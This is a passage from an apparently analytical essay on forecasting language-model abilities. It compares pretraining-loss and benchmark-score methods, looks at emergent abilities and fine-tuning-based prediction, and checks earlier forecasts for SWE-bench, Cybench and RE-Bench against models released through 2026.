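| FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | 3.58 and 3.63 | 4.04 and 3.88 |
| C4, general web pages | 3.58 and 3.61 | 4.78 and 4.75 |
| The Pile, a mixed collection without copyrighted parts | 3.41 and 3.41 | 4.68 and 4.70 |

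Within each row, the two architectures have similar losses in both columns. But the Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 have the same validation loss, 3.58, and very different losses on the test questions. The models trained on the Pile have the lowest validation loss but do worse on the questions than the FineWeb-Edu models. Most of the gap between FineWeb-Edu and C4 comes from MMLU. The C4 models do slightly better on HellaSwag and PIQA, so no correction to the loss would rank the two datasets correctly on every task.

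The match between architectures isn't perfect either. The Llama and Mamba models trained on FineWeb-Edu had the same loss, 2.90, on held-out FineWeb-Edu text, but losses of 5.73 and 5.27 on the easier ARC questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also measured loss on the correct answers rather than accuracy. Their Mamba model's loss on the harder ARC questions fell along a regular curve even though its accuracy never rose above chance, so a forecaster couldn't have used the curve to predict when the model would start to beat chance.

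In a small test, Lourie, Cho and colleagues compared the accuracy of two versions of the transformer. The versions apply normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range, at different points in each layer. On several tasks, including the easier ARC questions, models with similar losses had similar accuracy, whichever version they used. They call this the perplexity–capability correspondence and expect it to hold as long as the training data do not change.

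If Lourie, Cho and colleagues are right, a developer can choose between architectures without forecasting any scores, because the one that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less to reach a given level of ability. But they don't claim that this makes the abilities themselves predictable, and they warn that the relationship between loss and ability breaks when the data change. New generations of models often use new data, so a forecaster looking one generation ahead can't rely on that relationship.

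Architecture may also matter more than these experiments suggest. A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), adding experts kept lowering the pretraining loss, but beyond a certain size it raised the loss on mathematical reasoning. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) reports a close link between pretraining loss and error on many tasks, whatever share of the model was active. On some tasks, though, models with a smaller active share did worse than others with a similar loss, perhaps because they do less computation for each token they write.

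### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

Loss on general web text is only loosely related to performance on any particular task, and scores on a hard task may be close to zero for every model a developer can afford to train. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, try to avoid both problems. They run the candidate model over a worked solution to a test problem, written by a human expert or a strong model, and record how well it predicts each token. A model that couldn't solve the problem alone may still assign a high probability to the right step once it has seen the earlier steps.

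Suppose the expert's next word is "divide", and the candidate gives it a probability of 20%, behind "multiply" at 50%. The loss on that word is 1.61, and the word ranks second in the candidate's predictions, which puts it in the top five. Patel and colleagues use ten measurements of this kind and average each in eight ways, for example by giving more weight to rare words or to points where the candidate's prediction was uncertain, for a total of 80 proxy metrics.

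In one study's first experiment, researchers ranked 18 reasoning models from six base families on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They trained a simple ranking formula on the models' scores on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, repeating this for every possible split. The formula's rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 would be a perfect ranking, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. A weighted loss computed on the expert solutions reached 0.33, so better text alone doesn't explain the formula's higher correlation.

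This is strong evidence that loss on general text is a poor way to compare reasoning models from different developers. It is weaker evidence about scores, because the ranking formula learned from the models' scores on four benchmarks, which the loss measures did not use. When Patel and colleagues used those scores only to choose one of the 80 metrics, the correlation was 0.54. Their main comparison also omits the obvious alternative of ranking the models by their average score on the same four benchmarks, which might have done well too.

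The second experiment is closer to the choice developers face. Patel and colleagues used models with 4 to 90 million parameters to predict which of 25 text collections would produce the best model with 1 billion parameters. Their best metric ranked more than 85% of the pairs of collections correctly, using about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute. Small models' benchmark scores needed roughly 10,000 times as much compute to do as well, so scores are a poor guide when the only available models are too weak for the test.

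The third experiment used curves fitted to the first 80,000 steps of one training run, for the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-3-7B, to predict its accuracy at 1.4 million steps, after about 18 times as much compute. The average error over ten benchmarks was 2.4 points for the proxy metrics, 5.9 for web-text loss and 5.5 for compute. Loss did slightly worse than counting training steps, and a forecaster knows the number of steps in advance but not the final loss. The proxies had the lowest error on only five of the ten benchmarks. Loss was best on three, including the easier ARC questions, where its error was 0.1 points, but its error on the harder ARC questions was 13.1 points.

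These results come from a single run on fairly easy multiple-choice tests. No single metric was best in every experiment, and Patel and colleagues haven't tried the method on mixture-of-experts models or agent tasks.

The method falls between black-box forecasting and white-box scaling methods. The forecaster doesn't need the model's parameters or training records, but does need the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens at every point in a solution an expert wrote. Outsiders can't get these probabilities for most closed models, so they can't evaluate those models this way. A closed model can still be the expert, because the method uses only the expert's text.

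### After post-training

Pretraining loss describes the base model, but most people use post-trained models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess to study how the two are connected, because they could repeat the whole training process many times. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then fine-tuned them on examples that worked through possible moves before choosing one. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on puzzles, rewarding a model only when it found every correct move.

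Pretraining loss predicted the final results very well. The rank correlation between loss and the share of puzzles solved was 0.93 in size with little reinforcement learning and 0.99 with the most. Loss predicted performance after a lot of reinforcement learning better than it predicted performance before any. Shen and colleagues summarise their results as

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀C − log₁₀C₀),

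where R is the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt, L is the pretraining loss, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. The function f converts loss into performance at that reference amount. The function g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it depends on the number of parameters, N, and more strongly on the number of pretraining tokens, T.

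Even in this favourable setting, loss isn't quite sufficient to predict task performance. Suppose two models have the same loss and both solve 40% of the puzzles at the reference amount of reinforcement learning compute, but one gains 5 points from each tenfold increase in that compute and the other gains 8. With a tenth of the reference amount, they would solve 35% and 32%.

The same pattern appeared in 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model trained mostly on mathematical text. But within each experiment, every model had the same pretraining data and the same kind of post-training. The results therefore support using loss to predict performance within one recipe, but don't test whether it works across recipes. The fitted law also implies that the best share of compute to use for reinforcement learning rises with total compute, from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28%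 for one with 680 million. If that continues at larger sizes, a growing share of training would happen after the pretraining loss is final.

Other studies found a weaker connection between loss and task performance. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026), a paper about training robots, summarises two of them. Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that language models with similar pretraining losses could differ substantially after fine-tuning, and Springer and colleagues found in 2025 that very long pretraining could make the fine-tuned model worse.

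Scores from partway through post-training can also mislead. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeating the same fine-tuning examples more times could raise a model's score before reinforcement learning but lower its score afterward. Using more fine-tuning examples improved Mistral models both before and after reinforcement learning, but improved Qwen3 models only before it.

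A model's success over several attempts may be a better guide, because it includes problems that the model can solve only occasionally. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), checkpoints that solved more problems within a given number of attempts generally still solved more after reinforcement learning. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) predicts gains on individual problems. Separate reinforcement learning runs from the same base model tended to improve on the same problems, while different base models improved on different ones. Existing checkpoints from other runs predicted these gains better than information available before any post-training, so the forecaster may have to do one run to predict the next.

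Reasoning before answering further weakens the link between loss and task performance. A model's pretraining loss is the same whether it answers at once or reasons for an hour, so loss can't explain any difference between the two results. Ruan and colleagues' curves for GSM8K showed that this difference can be large. A loss-based forecaster can fit a separate curve for each way of running the model, but needs results from models that already perform well when run that way. Score-based methods need such results too, but they have the advantage that public scores increasingly come from finished models that reason before answering.

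### The experiment that would settle it

In a fair test, both methods would predict the same target models' scores on the same tasks, with the same elicitation, and the forecasters would commit to their predictions before anyone had the results. The loss-based forecasters would get a series of small models trained with each target's recipe. The score-based forecasters would get public scores for other models and perhaps the scores of one small relative of each target. Some targets should differ from earlier models only in size, which favours the loss-based method, and others should be trained on new data. The test should also cover models after post-training, since those are the models most users and governments care about.

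No published study appears to have used both losses and scores to forecast the same models' task performance in advance. Patel and colleagues come close. They used loss, compute and their own metrics to predict OLMo-3-7B's final scores, but this was a backtest on one run and included no forecast from other models' public scores. Hu and colleagues compared past accuracy with losses as predictors on many more runs, also in a backtest. OpenAI registered its GPT-4 predictions in advance, and Ruan and colleagues fixed their formulas before their test models came out, but neither had a forecast from the other method for the same models.

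## Can either approach foresee abilities that appear suddenly?

Emergence is an ability's rise from near chance to high performance over a narrow range of scale or training. It is the hardest case for forecasting from evaluation results alone, because before the rise every known model scores about the same on the task, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

Suppose a multiple-choice test has 500 questions with four options each, and the three best models score 24%, 26% and 25%. All three are about what guessing would give, and both of these invented curves fit them:

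score = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(C − 5) and score = 0.25 + 0.75 × σ(C − 10),

where C is general ability. If the best model has a C of 0, the curves give it 25.5% and 25.0%, and a tester would need about 30,000 questions to tell these apart with reasonable confidence. But for a future model with a C of 5, they give 62.5% and 25.5%.

A developer who can see the training losses has a similar problem, because a falling loss doesn't show how low it must get before the evaluation score starts to rise.

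### Real jumps and all-or-nothing scores

The term "emergent ability" comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which defines it as an ability that larger models have and smaller ones don't. The paper concludes that extrapolating the performance of smaller models isn't enough to predict such abilities.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, a model gets credit only if every step is right, and mistakes on different steps are independent. Models that get each step right with probability 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 solve about 0.1%, 11%, 35% and 60% of the problems. Accuracy on each step can therefore improve steadily while the overall score stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that the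 rise looks even more like a jump when researchers test only a few models along the curve.

If abilities seem to appear suddenly only because tests give no credit for partly correct answers, forecasters can often recover the gradual improvement that the scores hide. An outsider who can read a model's answers could give credit for each correct step. They could also let the model try each problem many times. With 100 attempts at each of 100 ten-step problems, a model that gets each step right 50% of the time should succeed about 10 times in total, and one that gets each step right 60% of the time should succeed about 60 times. With only one attempt per problem, both would usually score 0% or 1%. Repeated attempts don't help with four-option multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random is still right a quarter of the time.

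Some jumps remain even when researchers use smoother scores. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives modular arithmetic and transliteration into the phonetic alphabet as examples. It also criticises a statistic that the 2023 reply used to count emergent tasks. If four models score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% on a task, the statistic is 8.5 (the total gain of 85 points divided by the median step of 10), which is too low for the task to count as emergent.

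The most careful evidence for real thresholds comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same English and Chinese text and tested checkpoints on 12 tasks. On eight, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K), all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then improved gradually. 28 smaller models, trained on at most 500 billion tokens each, stayed close to chance on these four.

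Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The probability of the correct answer stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, which is lower for better predictions, improved before the threshold, but only towards 0.75. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% gets that score, since (1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. A model could therefore make the early improvement by becoming less confident in wrong answers, without any knowledge of the subject.

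The format of the test may still explain part of the MMLU result. Bhagia and colleagues' small models beat chance when they didn't have to reply with a letter, so part of the ability that appears at a loss of 2.2 may be skill at handling lettered options. The format can't explain the GSM8K result, because GSM8K has no answer options.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of these abilities as contested. The dispute matters less for forecasting than it seems, because even a smooth curve can be impossible to extrapolate from its flat end, and people often care about all-or-nothing results. For example, a program that is 90% correct may not run.

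### Predicting the rise from related benchmarks

Ruan and colleagues' method predicts a model's score on a task from its scores on other benchmarks. They tested it on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models.

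Ruan and colleagues usually set a compute limit that gave them 47 weaker models for fitting and 30 stronger ones for testing. The two arithmetic tasks were too easy at that limit, because many of the 47 models already got nearly everything right. For those tasks, they cut the limit to a quarter and removed GSM8K from the input benchmarks.

Their published formulas show how steep each curve is and the highest point reached by the models used to fit it. The table converts ability into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to reach it.

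| Task | Score on the fitted curve at the compute limit | Increase in compute that raises the score from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 16% | 6 times |
| Two-digit multiplication | 18% | 95 times |
| Unscrambling words | 9% | 157 times |
| Questions in Persian | 2% | 78 times |

Only subtraction appears abruptly on this scale. If each model in a family uses ten times the compute of the one before, one model could score below 10% on subtraction and the next above 90%. The other three abilities develop over about two orders of magnitude of compute, so they look sudden only when there are few models to plot.

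Ruan and colleagues report accurate predictions on all four tasks, much larger errors from fits that used compute alone, and still larger errors from fits that used only the number of parameters. They also varied the boundary between weaker and stronger models, which they set either by compute or by score on the task itself. Over the whole range of boundaries, the benchmark-based method had a much lower error than the compute-based one in seven of eight comparisons.

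This is good evidence that a forecaster can predict the steep part of a curve from the beginning of the rise. But the method did have data from the beginning of the rise, since some of the fitted models already scored slightly above chance. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they note that the uncertainty can be wider when few models score above chance, as with the Persian questions.

Ruan and colleagues' live forecast from May 2024 covered the same four tasks. They checked it on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B, and report that the predictions held up. But the subtraction curve predicts 99.9% for any model as capable as Llama-2-70B, so the strongest new models' scores on that task were easy to predict. The word and Persian tasks were better tests, because their curves predict a little over 40% and 16% for such a model. As with GPT-4, the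 forecasts needed each new model's own scores on the input benchmarks.

The method did less well on another task, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet. It predicted a rise in performance but didn't match the shape of that rise, perhaps because none of the input benchmarks measures anything similar. A forecaster can check for this weakness beforehand by seeing whether the new task resembles the benchmarks in the table.

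### Predicting the rise from a loss threshold

A developer who knew Du and colleagues' threshold in advance could use it to predict which planned model would be the first to do better than chance. In the earlier invented example, the irreducible loss was 1.7 and a small model had a loss of 2.30. If the threshold were 2.20, the loss law implies that reaching it would take about 38 times as much compute as the small model used.

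Du and colleagues found the loss threshold by training models past it. They agree with Wei and colleagues that extrapolating scores from models with higher losses can't predict these abilities. All four tasks have nearly the same threshold, but this is limited evidence that other hard tasks share it, because two of the four use the same problems in different languages and the other two are both multiple-choice exams.

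Du and colleagues' figure of 2.2 also applies only to their training text and tokenizer. They suggest comparing differently trained models by their loss on a shared validation text, which puts the losses on a common scale. But Lourie and colleagues' comparison of C4 and RedPajama showed that models can have the same loss on a shared text and still perform differently.

### Fine-tuning models to bring the rise forward

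Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to predict the loss at which models start to beat chance on a task, using only models that hadn't reached it. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of the task lets it beat chance at a higher loss than it could with prompting alone, and that more examples raise that loss further. A developer can therefore fine-tune weak models on fewer and fewer examples, measure the loss at which they start to beat chance each time, and extrapolate to an ordinary prompt with only a few examples.

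They describe performance as flat down to a certain loss and then rising in a straight line:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the score at chance, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. Fine-tuning on D examples changes E according to

E(D) = k × log(D)^α + c,

where k, α and c are fitted constants.

In an invented example, α is 1, and the best available model has a loss of 2.1 and scores at chance when prompted. The rise begins at a loss of 2.3 with 5,000 fine-tuning examples and at 2.2 with 500. Each tenfold cut in examples lowers the starting point by 0.1, so the developer can forecast that with a five-example prompt the rise will begin at 2.0, a loss no available model has reached.

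Snell and colleagues tested this on OpenLLaMA, an open model family. They fitted the curves to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored essentially at chance on all four tasks, and checked the predictions against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four predictions were within 0.1 of the loss at which the rise began. They then left out the later checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked.

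| Task | How much more compute the first model above chance needed than the best model in the fit |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

These are the earliest successes, and on GSM8K a forecast from somewhat later checkpoints narrowly missed. The tolerance of 0.1 is also generous, because an error of that size in the loss could mean a large error in model size. When Snell and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2, they calculated that lowering its loss by 0.15 would take about 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

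A factor of four in compute gives modest warning, about a year if a developer's training compute grew fourfold each year. Snell and colleagues contrast it with OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts, which spanned a thousandfold increase in compute. However, those forecasts covered only problems that small models could already solve occasionally.

The Llama 2 forecast concerned APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16% of them when given one attempt at each. Snell and colleagues predicted that performance would start to improve at about 250 to 500 billion parameters if larger models were trained on the same data. They couldn't check this, because no such model existed. But the experiment shows that fine-tuning makes the improvement appear in smaller models on a harder task too.

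In another test, they correctly predicted that a second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, would start to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. This time they measured both versions' losses on the same held-out web text. A developer could use the method to compare training data without paying to train the larger models.

Outsiders can use this white-box method only on open-weight models. It also needs training examples for the task, which may be hard to get for tasks such as a month-long software project. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many skills, as agent tasks do. If a fine-tuned model can do something dangerous, anyone with the weights and enough examples may be able to produce that ability before it appears in ordinary models.

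### Looking for a precursor inside the model

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicts when a model will learn induction, a simple form of copying, during a single training run. If a text contains "A B" and later another "A", a model capable of induction predicts that "B" will come next. Before a model can do this, one of its attention heads (components that pass information between positions in the text) usually learns to look at the previous token. Howe measured how strongly a head did this and treated a certain level as a warning that induction would follow.

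Howe first trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, changing only the random seed. Copying appeared after between 5,650 and 7,400 training steps. The alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier, or about 15% of training. The models' alarms came in almost the same order as their copying, with a rank correlation of 0.977.

Howe then fixed the rule that copying would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and tested it blind on new runs. Copying appeared within that interval in 10 of 10 runs with a wider model and less repetition in the text, and in 9 of 10 runs with a new artificial language.

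To test for false alarms, Howe also trained 18 models that couldn't learn to copy, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer. None set off the alarm. Later, Howe designed a language in which looking at the previous token was useful for something other than copying, and the simple alarm went off in all 10 runs where copying was impossible. Combining it with a sign of early copying behaviour removed these false alarms.

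One of Howe's preregistered predictions failed. Howe had planned to compare the alarm with training loss by rank correlation alone, but a loss threshold also reached 0.977. However, the loss threshold came only 50 steps before the ability appeared, while the internal signal came 975 steps before it. A forecasting method can therefore rank runs almost perfectly and still give very little warning.

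The fixed interval also depended on the training settings. Halving the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Across 80 runs, the alarm usually came about 84% of the way to the ability's appearance, and a rule based on that proportion passed a third blind test in all 5 runs. If the same proportion held for an ability that appeared on day 60 of a large training run, the developer would have about nine days' warning.

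Nothing yet shows that the forecast would hold outside Howe's controlled tests, which involve tiny models, artificial languages and one simple copying ability. Howe also registered the predictions in a personal code repository rather than with a third party. Public checkpoints from the Pythia, OLMo and OLMo 2 families show the precursor forming before copying, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing closely.

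Researchers also already knew what to look for inside the model, but they have no comparable precursor for most of the abilities that worry developers and governments. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it could widen as models grow. A company usually has only one run of its largest model, so it can't calibrate an alarm on 30 training runs that differ only in their random seed.

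### What each method can warn of

Outsiders can best forecast a sudden ability when the task is known, a few models have begun to beat chance, and existing benchmarks cover the skills the task needs. They can then use Ruan and colleagues' method, which doesn't require training losses. The evidence for that method includes predictions they published in advance. A developer can also fit a curve from loss to score under these conditions, but Lourie and colleagues' irregular tasks are a reason to check it against the benchmark-based forecast.

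When every model is at chance on a known task, scores on other benchmarks show that general ability is rising but not how much of it the task requires. When Ruan and colleagues moved to a harder set of benchmarks, they left out IFEval and MuSR, which test instruction following and multi-step reasoning, because no existing open model did meaningfully better than chance on them. Fine-tuning has the best evidence as a way to predict when models will start to succeed, but only for models trained with up to about two to four times as much compute. Giving partial credit and allowing repeated attempts are cheaper, and an outsider can try them on a closed model, but they help only if the model sometimes gets part or all of an answer right.

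Neither approach can warn specifically about an ability that nobody has thought to test. A falling loss or a rising capability index suggests that the next model will be better in general, but doesn't show which new abilities it will have. A warning signal from inside the model doesn't help either, because someone first has to connect it with the ability. Testing for more abilities helps more than fitting a better curve. Once someone notices an ability, researchers can write a test for it and run it on a dozen older open models to see how the ability developed. This is too late to warn about the first model that has the ability, but it gives forecasters a rate of improvement to use for later models.

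## Did extrapolations from public results hold for later models?

Several forecasts from public results are now old enough to check against later models. Pimpale and colleagues made live forecasts for January 2026, about a year ahead. Zhang and colleagues ran a large backtest. METR and Epoch AI published growth rates that can easily be converted into predictions for models released afterwards.

### What a compute budget can buy

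Zhang and colleagues asked how high a post-trained model can score, given the compute used to pretrain its base model. Their main data came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of open models on six benchmarks.

They didn't fit a curve to the best model at each level of compute, because one freak result could set it. A model called Benchmaxx-Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scores 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on the same base scores 36%. Zhang and colleagues don't try to explain the gap, although the name is a hint. They estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute instead:

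limit = y₀ + L × σ(a + b log₁₀C).

Here C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest value the curve can take, and y₀ + L is the highest. The fit restricts b to zero or more, so that extra compute never lowers the limit. It penalises a model above the curve 49 times as heavily as one the same distance below, so the best fit leaves about 2% of models above the curve. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted limit is 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

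To test whether the limits held for later models, they split the models into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the others covering each of the next three quarters, up to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the share of later models under the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On MATH, too many later models exceeded the limit, mainly in the earliest test. The same happened to a lesser extent on IFEval, the instruction-following test.

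Only 2% of models should exceed the limit, so a coverage error of minus 2 points means that twice as many did. Coverage counts the models above the limit but doesn't measure how far above it they are. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the coverage error was 2.2 points for the sigmoid and 3.6 for a flat limit that ignores compute, so including compute reduced the error by only 1.4 points.

These tests also stayed inside the range of compute the earlier models covered, so they show that a limit can last for another quarter, but not that the curve can be extended to larger training runs. Large models were scarce in the later data. Zhang and colleagues' count of common base models covers 1,115 models in the last period, only ten of which used a base with more than 14 billion parameters. In Epoch AI's results, which include closed models, they found that GPQA scores rose with compute, but scores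 on MATH and OTIS Mock AIME showed no such pattern.

A longer test used open models that the leaderboard had never covered, released from April 2024 to March 2026. Zhang and colleagues report 2,400 of these models, although their breakdown by base model adds up to 1,346. Some belong to families such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, which appeared around or after the leaderboard's closure in March 2025. The best new scores were still below the old limits on most tasks, a stronger result than the quarterly ones because some of these models came a year later. MATH was again the main exception. Its limit rose mostly for models with a lot of compute, with little sign of a general rise for those with less.

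A separate fit estimates the limit from model size and date instead of compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the limit on MATH rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the limit on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% to 52%. Developers now train models of this size on far more text, so extra compute accounts for some of both increases. A forecaster who knew only a model's planned size would have been badly wrong on both benchmarks, but much more so on MATH.

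### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues faced a harder test because they were forecasting the performance of models that didn't exist yet. They made separate forecasts for a deliberately simple agent and for the best set-up anyone would find. The simple agent had a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and had to finish within 50 messages and 2 million tokens.

| Benchmark and set-up | Forecast | Closest result by January 2026 | Quality of the comparison |
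|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | 54% | about 76% | Similar agent, but different tools and limits |
| SWE-bench Verified, best set-up | 87% | 80.9% | Good, though the developer ran the test |
| Cybench, simple agent | 55% | No fair comparison | |
| Cybench, best set-up | 66% | 82% | Fair, since testers often drop some tasks |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | Poor, since the result covers five of seven tasks |

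**SWE-bench Verified.** The best score came from Claude Opus 4.5. There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that collects developers' own figures, dates it to 24 November 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* also takes 80.9% as the best result of the year. The forecast of 87% was therefore about 6 points too high. (Pimpale and colleagues also give 85% in one place, which would make the miss 4 points.)

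No published result seems to test the models of January 2026 with their simple agent. The closest substitute is mini-SWE-agent, which gives every model only a command line. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both score 76.4% in Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). A blog post, gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), reports 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5 on another leaderboard that allows only a command line. By these scores, the forecast for the simple agent was about 22 points too low.

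The set-up may explain some of that gap. The cap of 50 messages could have stopped some attempts early, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly when Epoch upgraded its agent software, test environments and token limits in February 2026. But the set-up probably doesn't explain all 22 points, because GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 69.0% with mini-SWE-agent, which offers fewer tools than Pimpale and colleagues' agent.

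Pimpale and colleagues overestimated how far the best set-up would outperform the simple one. They forecast a difference of 33 points, because in 2024 good agent software had nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score. By January 2026 the difference was about 5 points. Developers had probably trained their models to do more of this work unaided, which left less for the software to add. Epoch AI notes in its review of the 2025 forecasts that many laboratories optimise their models for this benchmark.

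Elo ratings, which Pimpale and colleagues used to measure general ability, were unlikely to capture gains specific to agent tasks. In their data, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o have almost the same rating (1284 and 1285), but with the simple agent Claude solves 33% of the software repair problems and GPT-4o solves 21%. The ratings come from people comparing chatbot answers, who don't see how well a model repairs software. If developers put more effort into training agents than into pleasing chatbot users, scores on agent tasks will rise faster than forecasts based on Elo.

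With the best set-up, Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. Claude Mythos Preview is listed at 93.9% in both Inside Job's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), from April, and Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), from May. Anthropic hadn't made that model generally available, but if it counts, the central estimate was about a month off.

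The same curve looks too optimistic in January and almost exactly right in April because the record stayed at 80.9% from late November through January and then jumped by 13 points. A smooth curve can't reproduce steps like these, so a forecast's measured accuracy on any single day depends partly on when models were released.

The central estimate for reaching 90% with the simple agent was January 2028. In Vals AI's results of 1 September 2026, ten models scored above 90% with mini-SWE-agent, including Claude Fable 5, which was released in June and scored 95.0%. The forecast was about a year and a half too late, even allowing for differences between the agents and for faults in the benchmark that make scores near the top hard to interpret.

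**Cybench** consists of 40 challenges from cybersecurity competitions. Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 66% for the best set-up, and Epoch AI's review gives 82% as the best result by the end of 2025. Testers run the benchmark differently. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it left out three challenges and counted a challenge as solved if at least one of several attempts succeeded.

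TakeOverBench lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55%, which matches the January forecast for the simple agent. This doesn't count as a successful forecast, because nothing connects the result with Pimpale and colleagues' agent.

They expected the best set-up to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. A web page titled *Cybench*, which summarises Anthropic's results on 35 of the 40 challenges, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a perfect score with one attempt per challenge. Anthropic released that model in February 2026, two months before the interval begins. AI World describes the same result as success within 30 attempts, and says that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve every challenge on the first attempt, which would move the date to about April 2026. The central estimate was about eight or ten months late, depending on which account is right. But solving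 all 35 challenges guarantees only 87.5% on the full set, so either model may have fallen just short of 90%.

**RE-Bench.** On METR's benchmark of machine-learning research tasks, the code a model starts with scores 0 and the level that human experts set scores 1. The forecast was 0.73, and Epoch AI's review reports 1.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, a gap of 0.40. The two numbers come from different set-ups. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 0.51 in Pimpale and colleagues' data and 0.61 in Epoch AI's, but a difference of 0.10 wouldn't close the gap. Gemini 3 Pro's average also covers only five of the seven tasks. Including the other two might close the gap, because the highest achievable score varies from 1.25 on one task to 2.53 on another.

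If the result stands, a model matched the expert baseline about a year before the central estimate of December 2026, but still within the 95% interval. Pimpale and colleagues' intervals all extend further after the central estimate than before it. The RE-Bench interval, for example, starts 16 months before the central estimate and ends more than six years after it. Of the three best-documented milestones, one arrived roughly on time and two arrived early.

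Epoch AI's review covers a survey in which 421 people answered the same questions, forecasting the best scores at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They could use any public information and any reasoning.

| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 82% |
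| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The median respondent and the fitted curve had similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, but the median respondent was far closer on RE-Bench. Overestimating scores on SWE-bench Verified was common. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that the scenario *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the middle of 2025, when the best score was 74.5%. On Cybench, some respondents had expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores because they might draw scrutiny. Forecasters of public results therefore have to predict what companies will disclose as well as what their models can do.

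The survey's uncertainty estimates were reasonable. Some respondents gave 80% intervals, and the share that contained the result ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, most of them in software, and runs each model on the same tasks. It then fits

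chance of success = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t)),

where t is the time the task takes a person and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose β is 1 and h is 60 minutes. The model then has a 50% chance on a one-hour task, 27% on a two-hour task and 12% on a four-hour task. The horizon describes how long people need for the task, and the model may finish much sooner.

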